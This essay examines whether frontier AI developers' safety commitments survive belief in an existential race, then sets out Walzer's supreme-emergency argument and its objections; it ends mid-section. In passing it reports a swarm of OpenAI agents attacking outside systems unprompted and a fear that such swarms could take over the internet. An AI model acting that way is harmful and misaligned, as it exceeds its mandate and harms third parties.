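# Whether AI safety commitments hold when developers believe a race is existential

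## What have AI developers promised, and what is an existential race?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models. Several of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have publicly promised to hold back models they cannot make safe. Some of the people behind those promises, and senior members of the US government, also say that a rival must not win the race to build advanced AI. These positions conflict because a rival can catch up or get ahead while a developer holds a model back.

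Both positions appear in Dario Amodei's November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei announced that Anthropic, the company he runs, had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Yet in the same essay Amodei called a full stop to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", and his first reason was that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

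In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei also wrote that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If each week of delay in training loses a week of lead, a six-week pause uses up roughly an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. A developer can absorb that loss once or twice. It is much less clear whether a developer would keep a promise that meant giving up the whole lead, or whether one who believed that losing meant disaster would be wrong to break it.

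### How the promises work

Safety commitments are an AI developer's public promises to limit its own training or release of models. Developers set them out in documents called safety policies. Anthropic (2023) published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By March 2026, eleven other companies had similar documents, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), written for the research organisation GovAI.

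Most of the important promises have an if-then form. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company must delay release or further development until certain safeguards are in place. The level of ability that triggers this requirement is called a capability threshold.

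In Karnofsky's worked example, the threshold is a model's ability to coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Once a model can do that, the company may offer it only in a form that would reliably prevent even a determined user from getting the advice. The company must also guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so well that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the model's training to refuse. If the company cannot do both, it should not release the model or even store it. In practice, this probably means pausing development earlier, when tests first suggest that the threshold is near.

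The tests are the weak point of these commitments. The direct way to find out whether a model has crossed Karnofsky's threshold would be to give novices money, time and the model, ask them to build the weapon, and compare their results with those of a group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so companies mostly give the model easier tasks, such as answering questions in biology and chemistry, and reason that a model that fails these is far from able to help a novice build the weapon. That reasoning works only while models fail the tasks. When a model passes, the company learns only that it can no longer rule out the danger. Someone, usually a company employee, then has to judge whether the commitment's "if" condition has been met.

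In May 2024, around the time of a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to the same idea in more general terms. They promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The text, preserved in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also lets signatories change their approach if they explain the change publicly. The signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

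These promises leave open what a developer owes when a rival makes no such promise, or makes one and ignores it. A unilateral commitment binds a developer whatever its rivals do, while a conditional one binds it only if they accept similar limits. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains both kinds. Anthropic commits to keeping its protections against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now, whatever its competitors do. Amodei has since added some unilateral steps. In September he promised outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. In November, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, he announced an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it to help improve its successors.

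Anthropic recommends the most demanding safeguards to the whole industry but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It does make some commitments that depend on its competitors' progress. One applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that could automate or greatly speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams, and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has catastrophic risk under control, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

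When a rival races ahead without safeguards, a conditional commitment lapses under its own terms, so the developer hasn't broken it. Under this pressure, a developer can break only a unilateral commitment. A company whose most demanding promises are nearly all conditional could therefore break none of its promises and still offer very little reassurance.

Neither kind of commitment is law, though related laws now exist. Anthropic describes its policy as a "voluntary framework" and deals with its legal duties, such as those under the California statute SB 53, in separate documents. The distinction matters when a developer wants to drop a limit, because Anthropic's board can change the company's policy after consulting a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, while changing a statute takes a legislature. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta,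 xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. President Trump called it "morally binding", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, but it creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala (2026) noted in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Voluntary commitments can still become law. Williams and Freund describe the companies' policies as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

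### Existential for whom?

An existential race is a competition in which a participant believes that losing would destroy or permanently ruin what it must protect. In AI, that could be a company, a nation or the future of humanity. People easily confuse these three, although losing one is very different from losing another.

The smallest stake in an existential race is the company's own survival. A developer that falls behind may lose customers, investors and staff, and eventually go under. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September before its November sequel, Amodei (2026) warned of a "race to the bottom" driven by commercial incentives. The forum post *Anthropic's Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm* describes a hypothetical in which Anthropic stops work on a model under its own policy and loses perhaps $2 billion of valuation a day, though that figure is a guess. On the day Amodei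 announced the real delay, Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Share prices move for many reasons, and a six-week delay is much smaller than an open-ended halt, but investors did not obviously punish the company for caution.

Anthropic's stated case for staying in the race treats the company's survival as a means to safer AI development. The company argues in its policy that if careful developers stopped while others went on, the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research, and "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This argument suits Anthropic's interests, but it may still be true.

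The US government talks about the race in terms of the nation. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, used three memoranda and a speech to set out what Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes as a wartime-speed programme. In a memo quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, he told commanders that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". He also promised a "wartime approach" to people and policies that stood in the way, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. CGTN (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, wrote around the end of May that winning the race meant removing regulatory hurdles. In July Trump told reporters, "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period." Greminger (2026) quotes the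 remark to object to it in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*.

Hegseth's statement is the most striking because he explicitly acknowledges a trade-off between speed and safety and chooses speed. He was writing about how fast the armed forces should adopt AI, though, not about when a company should train or release a frontier model. In these statements, the three men spoke of speed, dominance and winning, all of which a country can fail to achieve without being ruined. Trump's "win, period" comes closest to expressing a belief in an existential race, but even he didn't say what would happen to the loser. Peter Quaranto, writing for the Kroc Institute, says many national security elites believe America must win an AI arms race, and he doubts that an unrestrained one would make anybody safer.

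Humanity's future is the largest of the stakes, and Anthropic's statements are mostly about it. They describe two ways this future could be lost. The first is that an authoritarian state might get powerful AI before others do. Amodei expresses this fear in his September and November essays, and in the September essay he wrote that declining to build the technology may simply hand it to authoritarian powers. The second is that a careless developer from any country might get there first and lose control of its AI. The first fear overlaps with national security but is broader than concern for one country's safety, because Amodei sets democracies in general against authoritarian governments.

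Many of the people who fear losing the race also fear the technology. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that biological risks from AI might soon follow the cyber risks already present, with serious risks from autonomous AI not far behind. By September, after a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems without being asked to, he worried that a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Basu reported that Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market flotation warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put off his own company's flotation until it could "make confident safety decisions". Employees are worried too. In August, 1,224 people working at frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development.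 The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that they asked for preparation, not an immediate slowdown.

These people therefore see both winning carelessly and losing as disastrous. A commenter called RogerDearnaley, replying to StanislavKrym, explained the resulting logic with illustrative percentages. He supposed that things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds the most advanced AI and a 60% chance if any of its rivals does. If Anthropic stops alone, a rival builds it instead and the chance falls by 20 percentage points. If everybody slows down together, the chance may well improve, so the same person can sincerely ask for a general slowdown and refuse to slow down alone. The weakness in this argument is that every developer can make it by assuming that it is safer than its rivals, and they cannot all be right.

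Amodei would reject this description of his strategy. He writes that Anthropic's "Race to the Top", its plan to get competitors to copy good safety practices, does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But his remark about authoritarian states relies on much the same reasoning, and it is hard to see how he could hold that view without caring a great deal about who finishes first.

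### What can happen to a promise under pressure

When a commitment becomes hard to keep, a developer can keep it, reinterpret it, formally rewrite it or break it. Keeping it means doing what was promised even when that requires giving something up. A promise that the developer has never had to act on is untested. Restraint that nobody had promised does not count as a kept commitment either. Amodei presented the November delay as a proactive choice to meet a standard that Anthropic had only recently set itself, so the delay is evidence of willingness more than of an old promise holding.

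A commitment is reinterpreted if its words stay the same but the developer reads them so that they don't apply, most simply by deciding that a model has not quite reached the threshold. Williams and Freund report that one of Anthropic's own reasons for changing its policy was that the old version gave it an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, since that would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause.

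A commitment is formally rewritten if the developer changes the text openly and through its own procedure, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause. People disagree about how bad this is. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected some to be upset at the move away from "binding ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. But he pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. Timing seems important. A company that rewrites a limit years before reaching it may be responding to something it has learnt, but if it does so a week before the limit would have stopped a release, the effect is hard to distinguish from that of breaking it.

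A commitment is broken if it is still in force and its conditions hold, but the developer does not follow it, whether openly or in secret. Evidence from past wars and from AI companies can be sorted into these four outcomes.

The evidence on AI so far may come from a stage of the race when promises are easier to keep. Afterimage, another commenter on the November delay, did not expect Amodei to announce a fake pause unless AI far beyond human ability was less than a few months away, because cheating any earlier would lose trust for little gain. If that is right, a promise kept in 2026 is weak evidence that developers would keep it when it matters most. Wartime governments have already faced such moments. Their leaders had declared limits on what they would do, came to believe that survival was at stake, and left records of what they decided and why.

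## What is the supreme-emergency argument?

The American political theorist Michael Walzer gave the best-known defence of leaders who break a limit to save their people in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He borrowed the phrase "supreme emergency" from Winston Churchill, who used it early in the Second World War when he urged the British cabinet to violate Norway's neutrality. Walzer agreed that such emergencies exist but thought Churchill had declared one too early, and much of his argument is about how rarely the term applies.

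### The rule at stake

Just war theory, the tradition in which Walzer writes, has separate rules for starting a war and for fighting one. A state may go to war to resist aggression, for example, but both sides must then fight within the same limits, whichever was in the right. The central limit is civilian immunity, the rule that nobody may deliberately attack civilians. A pilot may never aim at civilians' homes. The theory sometimes permits a pilot to bomb an arms factory while foreseeing that some people living nearby will die, though Walzer wants commanders to make a real effort to spare them.

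Walzer bases this immunity on rights. Civilians have done nothing to make themselves liable to attack, so an attacker can't justify killing them by showing that it would be useful. This becomes harder to accept when the side with the just cause begins to lose. In 638 BC a Chinese ruler, Duke Hsiang of Sung, refused to attack a larger army while it was crossing a river, and lost the battle. Mao Zedong later mocked his "asinine ethics". Walzer sees Mao's point about rules that protect only a nobleman's honour, but civilian immunity protects lives.

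Walzer argues that leaders must fully respect civilian immunity until catastrophe is at hand, and only then may they break it. His maxim is "do justice unless the heavens are (really) about to fall". He therefore rejects absolutism, the view that leaders must respect civilian immunity even if a whole people perishes. He also rejects a compromise he calls the sliding scale, under which a side may break more rules the more just its cause is. He objects that soldiers who merely believe their cause is just will use the scale too, and that a good cause on one side takes nothing away from the rights of civilians on the other. Britain's fight against Hitler, for example, did not take away any of the Norwegians' rights.

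### The argument in steps

Walzer does not number his premises, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Civilians have a right to immunity from deliberate attack, and neither the justice of the attacker's cause nor the usefulness of the attack removes it.
2. Some defeats, such as those that end in the enslavement or massacre of a people, are so terrible that leaders may not accept them on their people's behalf.
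3. Sometimes such a defeat is close, and attacking civilians offers the only reasonable chance of preventing it.
4. In that situation, the need to prevent the disaster outweighs the civilians' right but does not cancel it.
5. Therefore leaders may, and perhaps must, order the attack. They still wrong the people they kill, and the permission lasts only as long as the danger.

The fourth step, which Walzer calls "override", is unusual because it means knowingly breaking a limit while still accepting that it is valid. He therefore rejects excuses that would make the decision easier. Many people took comfort in thinking that the civilians under British bombs were Germans and that some were Nazis. Walzer replies that a bomber cannot pick out the guilty, and that leaders who feel forced to bomb cities should admit they are killing innocent people.

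Overriding a rule is also different from using an exception written into it, because a leader who uses a written exception breaks no rule and has much less to answer for. Walzer thinks that the rules of war already allow for the ordinary extremities of combat and should make no further allowance for desperate cases. In *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, Waldron (2020) also reads Walzer as considering what happens, and what ought to happen, when the stakes are so high that the ordinary restraints are no longer viable, rather than as proposing to amend the laws of war.

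Walzer also does not expect leaders to be certain. He describes the decision to bomb as a wager of a "determinate crime" against an "immeasurable evil". The leaders know they will kill civilians, but they can only estimate how likely the enemy is to win and whether the bombing would prevent it. Even if they win, they may have been wrong to bomb, because they might have won without it. Walzer asks them to study the case as closely as they can, take the best advice, look for alternatives, and make sure that their fear is not "hysterical or self-serving". He puts no numbers on the probabilities and says only that the more certain a German victory seemed without the bombing, the easier it was to justify bombing.

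### Why the danger must be both grave and close

Walzer sets two conditions for a supreme emergency. The danger must be "of an unusual and horrifying kind", and it must be imminent.

If imminence were enough, the rule would give civilians very little protection, since every losing side eventually faces imminent defeat. Stanley Baldwin, a British politician, came close to accepting this in 1932. He doubted that any ban on bombing would last in wartime, because a man with his back to the wall will use any weapon he has, "whatever undertaking he has given about it". Walzer replies that people can accept death rather than kill the innocent, and that we often say it is their duty. He also rejects the comparison, because a country that is losing a war isn't necessarily about to die. It may lose some territory, pay heavy indemnities or have to accept a new form of government. These ordinary defeats,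 however painful, do not justify attacks on civilians. Walzer never defines the exact threshold, but he reserves the exception for a defeat "likely to bring disaster to a political community".

Walzer treats Nazism as different in kind from other threats. He describes it as a practice of domination so murderous, and so degrading even to those who might survive it, that the results of its final victory were beyond calculation. He openly assumes this judgement instead of arguing for it, and few readers will object. But his one clear example of a grave enough threat is therefore about as extreme as any in history. He is also wary of claims that other threats are as grave, since governments at war routinely describe their enemies as a threat to civilisation.

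A danger can be grave without being close enough to count as a supreme emergency, as Britain's mining of Norwegian waters shows. Churchill wanted to cut off Germany's supply of Swedish iron ore, and Britain laid the mines in April 1940. The enemy was the same Nazi regime that would threaten Britain's survival that summer, but the Allied armies had not yet fought a battle and the British still had full confidence in their navy. Walzer judged that they were after a quick victory and that the mining was "only a piece of expediency". Leaders may have other ways to prevent a disaster that is still some way off, and as long as they do, they must not attack the innocent.

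Walzer takes a similar view of distant dangers in an earlier chapter on when a state may strike first. He looks for a clear intent to injure, active preparation that makes the intent dangerous, and a situation in which waiting would greatly increase the risk. He does not count the military preparations of a classic arms race as a threat unless they break a limit the two sides have agreed on, formally or tacitly. That is his standard for starting a war, and it would be odd to accept a weaker one for killing civilians.

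Walzer also denies that a disaster counts as a supreme emergency if the government could prevent it by changing its own aims. In 1945 President Truman's advisers expected that an invasion of Japan might cause up to a million more American casualties and much higher Japanese losses. Defenders of the bombing of Hiroshima said that it prevented these losses. Walzer replies that Japan had already lost, and that the United States had to choose between invading and using the bomb only because it insisted on unconditional surrender. He thinks it should have tried negotiating first. In his view, the wish for a faster or more complete victory can never create a supreme emergency.

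### Why a community may do what a person may not

A person whose life is in danger may fight off the attacker but may not kill a bystander to survive. Walzer struggled to explain why a nation should have more freedom than a person. He thought the number of lives at stake couldn't be the only reason, because then large nations would be entitled to do more than small ones. In 1977 he concluded, "though not without hesitation and worry", that a threat to one nation could be enough to justify killing innocent people, and admitted that he wasn't sure he could account for the difference between nations and individuals.

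He gave a fuller answer in a lecture at the US Air Force Academy, published as Walzer (1988), *Emergency ethics*. He defines a supreme emergency as a time "when our deepest values and our collective survival are in imminent danger" (quoted in a review on Dissent's website). He wants to protect the political community itself, which carries a way of life from one generation to the next. He says that the loss of this "ongoingness" would be greater than any we can imagine, except the destruction of humanity (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*). He argues that individuals may choose to die rather than do wrong, but that leaders may not make that choice for everyone else, because protecting the community is "what political leaders are for". Lund (2011), *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, defends the doctrine partly because it fits the importance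 Walzer gives to political community in the rest of his work.

Unlike plain utilitarianism, the supreme-emergency argument lets leaders decide by adding up harms and benefits only in extreme cases. In *Just and Unjust Wars* Walzer imagines planners who kill 278,966 civilians, a number he made up, to save a larger but unknown number of people. He finds the act horrifying even if the sum is right, and thinks that only respect for the victims' rights can stop such calculations. In *Emergency ethics* he contrasts this "rights normality" with a "utilitarianism of extremity", which takes over only when the community's survival is at stake. Until that point, leaders may not kill a thousand civilians to save ten thousand people, but after it only usefulness and proportion limit what they may do.

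### Acting rightly and still being guilty

According to Walzer, leaders who cross the threshold for good reasons have done what their office required. He still calls them "murderers, though in a good cause", and says they must bear the guilt.

The idea goes back to Walzer's 1973 essay on "dirty hands", a term he took from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre. In the essay, which appears in *Public Ethics*, he tried to reject absolutism without denying that the leader faces a real moral dilemma. His examples were much less extreme than the bombing of cities. In one, a decent politician wins an election by promising a corrupt party boss control of school construction contracts. In another, a leader orders the torture of a suspect who may know where bombs are hidden. Walzer later became much stricter, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and wrote that only a threat to the community's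 continued existence could justify dirty hands.

Walzer's view that the leader's act is both right and wrong sounds contradictory. We normally justify an act by denying that it was wrong, or excuse it by admitting the wrong and explaining why the person was not fully to blame. Walzer wants the leader to have a justification and still admit the wrong. Bellamy reports in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war* that the philosopher Brian Orend regards a supreme emergency as a moral tragedy, in which leaders commit a severe moral violation whichever viable option they choose. Walzer also thinks both choices are terrible, but he still holds that leaders must choose to save the community.

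The guilt has a practical purpose, because a leader who sees nothing to regret has less reason to stop when the danger has passed. Walzer says that people who have done terrible things in an emergency must find a way to reaffirm the values they overthrew. He does not want courts to punish them, and he admits that the right form of blame is "radically unclear". After the war Britain gave peerages to other well-known commanders but not to Arthur Harris, who had led the bombing of German cities. Walzer saw this as a small, rather unfair step towards restoring the rule. He would have preferred Churchill to tell the country openly about the wrongs done to secure its survival.

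### Rawls's narrower version

The American political philosopher John Rawls also accepted the exception. In *50 Years After Hiroshima* (1995), he called both the fire-bombing of Japanese cities and the atomic bombing of Hiroshima "very great wrongs", but allowed that leaders might go beyond the normal limits in an extreme crisis. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he wrote that he did not depart from Walzer in any significant respect.

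Rawls gives different reasons from Walzer, who asks whether a particular community faces destruction. Rawls says Britain was permitted to bomb German cities because Nazism threatened civilised life everywhere and the future of constitutional democracy was at stake, and he does not mention Britain's own survival. He allows the exception on behalf of what he calls well-ordered societies, which are not aggressive and respect basic human rights.

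Walzer and Rawls agree about Britain because the Nazis threatened both Britain and the wider world. They could easily disagree about a small country facing annihilation by a neighbour with no larger ambitions. Walzer would probably let its leaders override civilian immunity, while Rawls's reasons might require them to accept their country's destruction. Waldron similarly asks whether the stake has to be the extinction of a society or of a whole civilisation. Medina (2024) asks whether the exception fits Rawls's Kantian theory of justice at all, since it depends so heavily on consequences.

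### From two conditions to five

Even if a danger is grave and imminent, breaking the limit may not be the right response. Walzer touches on further conditions in his 1977 argument, and he and other writers later give them more weight.

One condition is last resort. Walzer applies this strictly to terrorists who claim to have had no alternative. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he complains that their violence is "ideologically last, not last in an actual series of actions", meaning that they say they have run out of options without having tried them. The encyclopedia objects that he shows no such suspicion when governments make the same claim, which seems a fair complaint.

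Breaking the limit must also have a reasonable chance of working. Walzer later imagined Jewish militants attacking German civilians in the 1940s. Even with genocide under way, he thought such attacks would have been excusable only if they had been likely to stop it, which he considered very unlikely. Finally, the response must be proportionate, so leaders must not do more harm than averting the disaster requires, or more than the disaster itself would do.

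Emergencies also end. Walzer dates Britain's from the defeat of France in the summer of 1940 to the summer of 1942, while Rawls says it ended at the close of 1941 or in 1942. The decisive evidence for Walzer is Churchill's remark in July 1942 that bombing had been Britain's answer to how it could win when it was fighting alone, but that Russia's resistance and America's entry into the war had opened up other possibilities. Walzer concludes that Britain should then have stopped bombing cities. The bombing continued until 1945, and most of the German civilians it killed died after the emergency had passed.

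These conditions make a test with five parts, in which proportion belongs partly to gravity and partly to necessity. Anyone who claims a supreme emergency should be able to answer yes to every question:

1. Gravity: would losing destroy a people or cause a comparable disaster, one clearly worse than the harm done by breaking the limit?
2. Imminence: is the disaster so close that waiting would throw away the last good chance to prevent it?
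3. Necessity: have the decision-makers tried the less harmful options or found good reason to rule them out, and are they breaking the limit no further than they must?
4. Chance of success: is there good reason to think that breaking the limit would prevent the disaster?
5. Limit in time: have they identified what would end the emergency, and will they restore the limit when it ends?

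## Do the objections to the argument succeed?

### May leaders ever kill civilians on purpose?

The five-part test assumes that a bad enough danger could permit leaders to kill civilians deliberately. Absolutists deny this, and the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe put their case in *Mr Truman's Degree* (1956). She protested against Oxford's decision to give Harry Truman an honorary degree, arguing that he had authorised mass murder at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, as Stuchlik (2024) recounts in *Elizabeth Anscombe on Murder*. Choosing to kill innocent people as a means to an end is "always murder", she wrote. Walzer also calls leaders who give such orders murderers, though in a good cause, and disagrees with Anscombe only about whether a cause can ever be good enough to permit the killing.

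An absolutist has to explain why a leader should let a whole people die. Per Bauhn's answer, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on terrorism, is that every innocent person has an absolute right not to be the intended victim of a killing. We are responsible for the killings we commit but, except in special circumstances, not for those that others choose to commit because we failed to stop them. On this view, if a leader refuses to bomb civilians and the enemy then massacres a people, only the enemy is to blame. This answer works better for private citizens than for leaders, because a government has taken on a duty to protect its people, which looks very much like a special circumstance. Even Bellamy, who shares Bauhn's conclusion, thinks people were right to condemn the Dutch peacekeepers who failed to protect the civilians of Srebrenica in 1995.

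Bellamy defends absolute immunity in a more practical way. He agrees that leaders in an emergency should use all the force they need, but argues that they can do so without aiming at civilians. He relies on the doctrine of double effect, which permits an act with a bad side effect if the aim is good, the harm is neither intended nor the means to the aim, and the good outweighs the harm. Walzer normally wants soldiers to take risks to spare civilians, but Bellamy would lift that duty in an emergency. Pilots could fly higher to avoid anti-aircraft fire, although more of their bombs would miss, and soldiers unsure whether someone was a combatant could assume that they were. He even thinks armies might be allowed to use small nuclear weapons against massed troops.

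This answers the charge that absolutism leaves leaders helpless, but it depends heavily on the difference between intending a death and foreseeing it. Anscombe also relied on that difference, though she warned that people who are unscrupulous about foreseen deaths can become murderers too. Dumitrescu (2019), in *Double Effect, Pacifism and Intentions*, doubts that it can justify even Anscombe's borderline case, the bombing of a munitions factory with civilians nearby. Neu, in *The supreme emergency of war*, argues that leaders with moral reasons to do something that will foreseeably kill innocent people already face a supreme emergency, whatever they intend. Bellamy admits he can't prove that fewer civilians would die under his rule, though he thinks it likely. If the rule permits a raid that kills thousands of civilians as long as nobody aimed at them, it protects them much less than the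 word "absolute" suggests.

Bellamy also argues that killing civilians doesn't work. Bombing cities diverts bombs from the enemy's army, and he finds it hard to recall a war that anyone won by killing civilians. If he is right, no leader could ever meet the test's conditions of necessity and success. The exemption would then be useless, but that wouldn't show that the principle was wrong. He is more persuasive about where desperate choices come from. A government may find that it can only bomb cities or do nothing because its air force spent the previous twenty years preparing to bomb cities. Anyone who pleads necessity should therefore have to explain why there are no alternatives.

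Absolutism remains consistent despite these objections, with a drawback that its defenders can reduce but not remove. If attacking civilians really were the only way to stop a genocide, absolutists would have to tell the victims to let it happen.

### Why only states?

The philosopher C. A. J. Coady asks why Walzer gives the exemption to states and not to other groups. *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster* (Primoratz, 2011) sets out the reasoning behind this objection. Many philosophers define terrorism as violence against innocent people for political ends. By that definition the British bombing of German cities was terrorism, and Walzer thinks some of it was justified. Yet he condemned terrorism by groups without a state, arguing that they have peaceful ways to press their case in a democracy and that terrorism is bound to fail under a totalitarian government. The second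 reason is awkward for him, because Nazi Germany was totalitarian and he was willing to let Britain gamble on terrorising its people.

He also gives the two kinds of fighter different advice. In a passage that Schwenkenbecher (2009) quotes in *Terrorism, Supreme Emergency and Killing the Innocent*, he writes that if militants really have tried everything else, the easy response is that "they should do nothing at all", but he doesn't give Churchill that advice.

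Walzer might reply that political communities are the highest value of international society. Coady answers that this favours states only if international society consists of recognised states. An insurgent organisation can also act for a political community, and that community can face destruction whether or not other governments recognise it. Coady then asks why, if insurgents qualify for the exemption, a huge corporation on which many people's livelihoods depend should not, or a single person with no other way out. The exemption is plausible only because it is so rare, and each new claimant makes it less plausible. He concludes that nobody should have it.

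Primoratz notes that when Walzer reprinted an essay on terrorism, he added that terrorism might be justified against a threat of genocide, though he thought no recent terrorists had faced one. That concession seems right, and it means Coady's complaint about states succeeds. But Coady's conclusion doesn't follow, because one can extend the exemption to peoples without a state and no further. Schwenkenbecher explains why it doesn't cover corporations. If a company's collapse would destroy a political community, only the danger to the community would count. The same applies to an AI company.

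### How bad must the danger be?

Primoratz thinks that Walzer sets the bar too low and gives several different accounts of where it lies. Walzer describes the danger as a threat to morality itself, an age of barbarism in which whole peoples are killed or enslaved, the extermination or enslavement of one nation, and a threat to a political community's "survival and freedom". Primoratz can make no sense of a threat to morality itself, because people go on thinking morally even in terrible conditions, as both inmates and guards did in Nazi and Soviet camps. "Survival and freedom" could refer to the lives of a people or only to the independence of their state. Losing a state is at most a political disaster, and may even be an improvement if the state was illegitimate.

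Primoratz therefore replaces supreme emergency with what he calls moral disaster, which covers only the extermination of an entire people or its ethnic cleansing from its land. Ethnic cleansing here means a policy of systematically and violently removing a people because of their religion, ethnicity or nationality. Foreign occupation, colonial rule and political oppression don't qualify, however unjust they are. Enslavement doesn't qualify either, partly because the word covers everything from ancient slavery to Soviet control of Eastern Europe, and partly because enslaved people can still hope for freedom. He also excludes the murder of one person or a small group, because the scale is smaller and because a people gives its members a shared past and future and a framework for their whole lives.

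Primoratz also requires a leader who faces a moral disaster to have very strong reasons to believe that attacking civilians will prevent it and that nothing else will. Walzer is less strict and allows leaders to wager when they cannot know what will work. Primoratz replies that Walzer focuses on the enormity of the threat and gives too little weight to the enormity of the killing. Primoratz argues that leaders may not gamble with innocent lives, even when their own people are desperate. He concludes that deliberately killing civilians is "almost absolutely wrong", and he condemns the whole bombing campaign against German cities, including the early part that Walzer defends. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he adds that there may be no case in history that meets both of his conditions.

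His boundary is a little inconsistent. He excludes enslavement partly because it can end, but he includes expulsion, even though an expelled people can sometimes return. Schwenkenbecher, who accepts most of his view, includes enslavement at one point. He is more convincing than Walzer on the main question, because someone who reserves the massacre of civilians for a threat to "everything decent in our lives" can't also allow it to save a government.

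### Do rights run out when they cost too much?

Bellamy and Brian Orend both accuse Walzer of inconsistency. He says that usefulness can never remove a civilian's right to immunity, but then makes usefulness the deciding test once the danger is great enough. Bellamy adds that civilians would lose their protection through no act of their own, and that immunity would become a privilege an opposing army grants them only until it faces that much danger.

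The usual reply is that a right can be very strong without being infinitely strong. Deontologists believe that some acts are wrong in themselves, whatever their results. According to Schwenkenbecher, a moderate deontologist can say that the killing of innocent people always counts against an act, and nearly always settles the matter, but that extreme consequences occasionally outweigh it. Primoratz makes the same point by noting that people who reject utilitarianism can still accept that consequences matter. Walzer invited the criticism with his phrase "utilitarianism of extremity", which suggests that he switches moral theories at the threshold, though he doesn't need to.

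Lund defends Walzer without that repair. He finds the doctrine morally troubling but thinks Walzer limits it narrowly. He also argues that it is consistent with Walzer's pluralism about the foundations of ethics and his doubts about whether abstract philosophy can answer pressing political questions. This is a fair answer to the charge of inconsistency, because a pluralist can describe a clash between two real values without contradicting himself, but it doesn't help a leader find the threshold.

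Daniel Statman raised a harder problem, which Benbaji (2010) sets out in *Dehumanization, Lesser Evil and the Supreme Emergency Exemption*. Suppose a large, evil state is about to exterminate a small, decent community. The community can save itself only with weapons of mass destruction, which would kill more innocent people than they would save. The exemption, as usually understood, permits this, so it can't rest on choosing the smaller harm. A moderate deontologist who measures harm in lives can't explain it either.

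Statman tries to justify the exemption by self-defence instead, because the number of people killed matters much less there. One person may kill ten guilty attackers to survive. But the enemy's children and street cleaners have attacked nobody, and their citizenship doesn't make them responsible for what their government does. He concludes that the exemption has no moral basis.

Benbaji tries to rescue it by considering the killers' beliefs as well as the number of deaths. He calls killing dehumanising when the killers believe that their victims have no moral worth and that killing them does good, and he thinks such killing is worse than ordinary murder. The destruction of the small community might then be worse than the deaths of two million innocent people on the other side. This is ingenious, but it makes the permission depend on what the enemy believes. A community would seem to have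 a weaker claim against an invader who only wanted its land, even if the invader meant to kill everyone in it.

It would be simpler to say that the small community may not use the weapons. Schwenkenbecher suggests this when she insists that leaders must not cause a greater emergency than the one they prevent. Her condition limits how far leaders may favour their own community, but Walzer was never sure he could justify that preference anyway.

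### Does there have to be an aggressor?

If enemy civilians keep their rights, it is unclear why the argument needs an enemy. A flood or an epidemic could be as grave and as imminent as an invasion. For example, a river might be about to drown an entire people, who could save themselves only by breaking a dyke and flooding a smaller neighbouring population.

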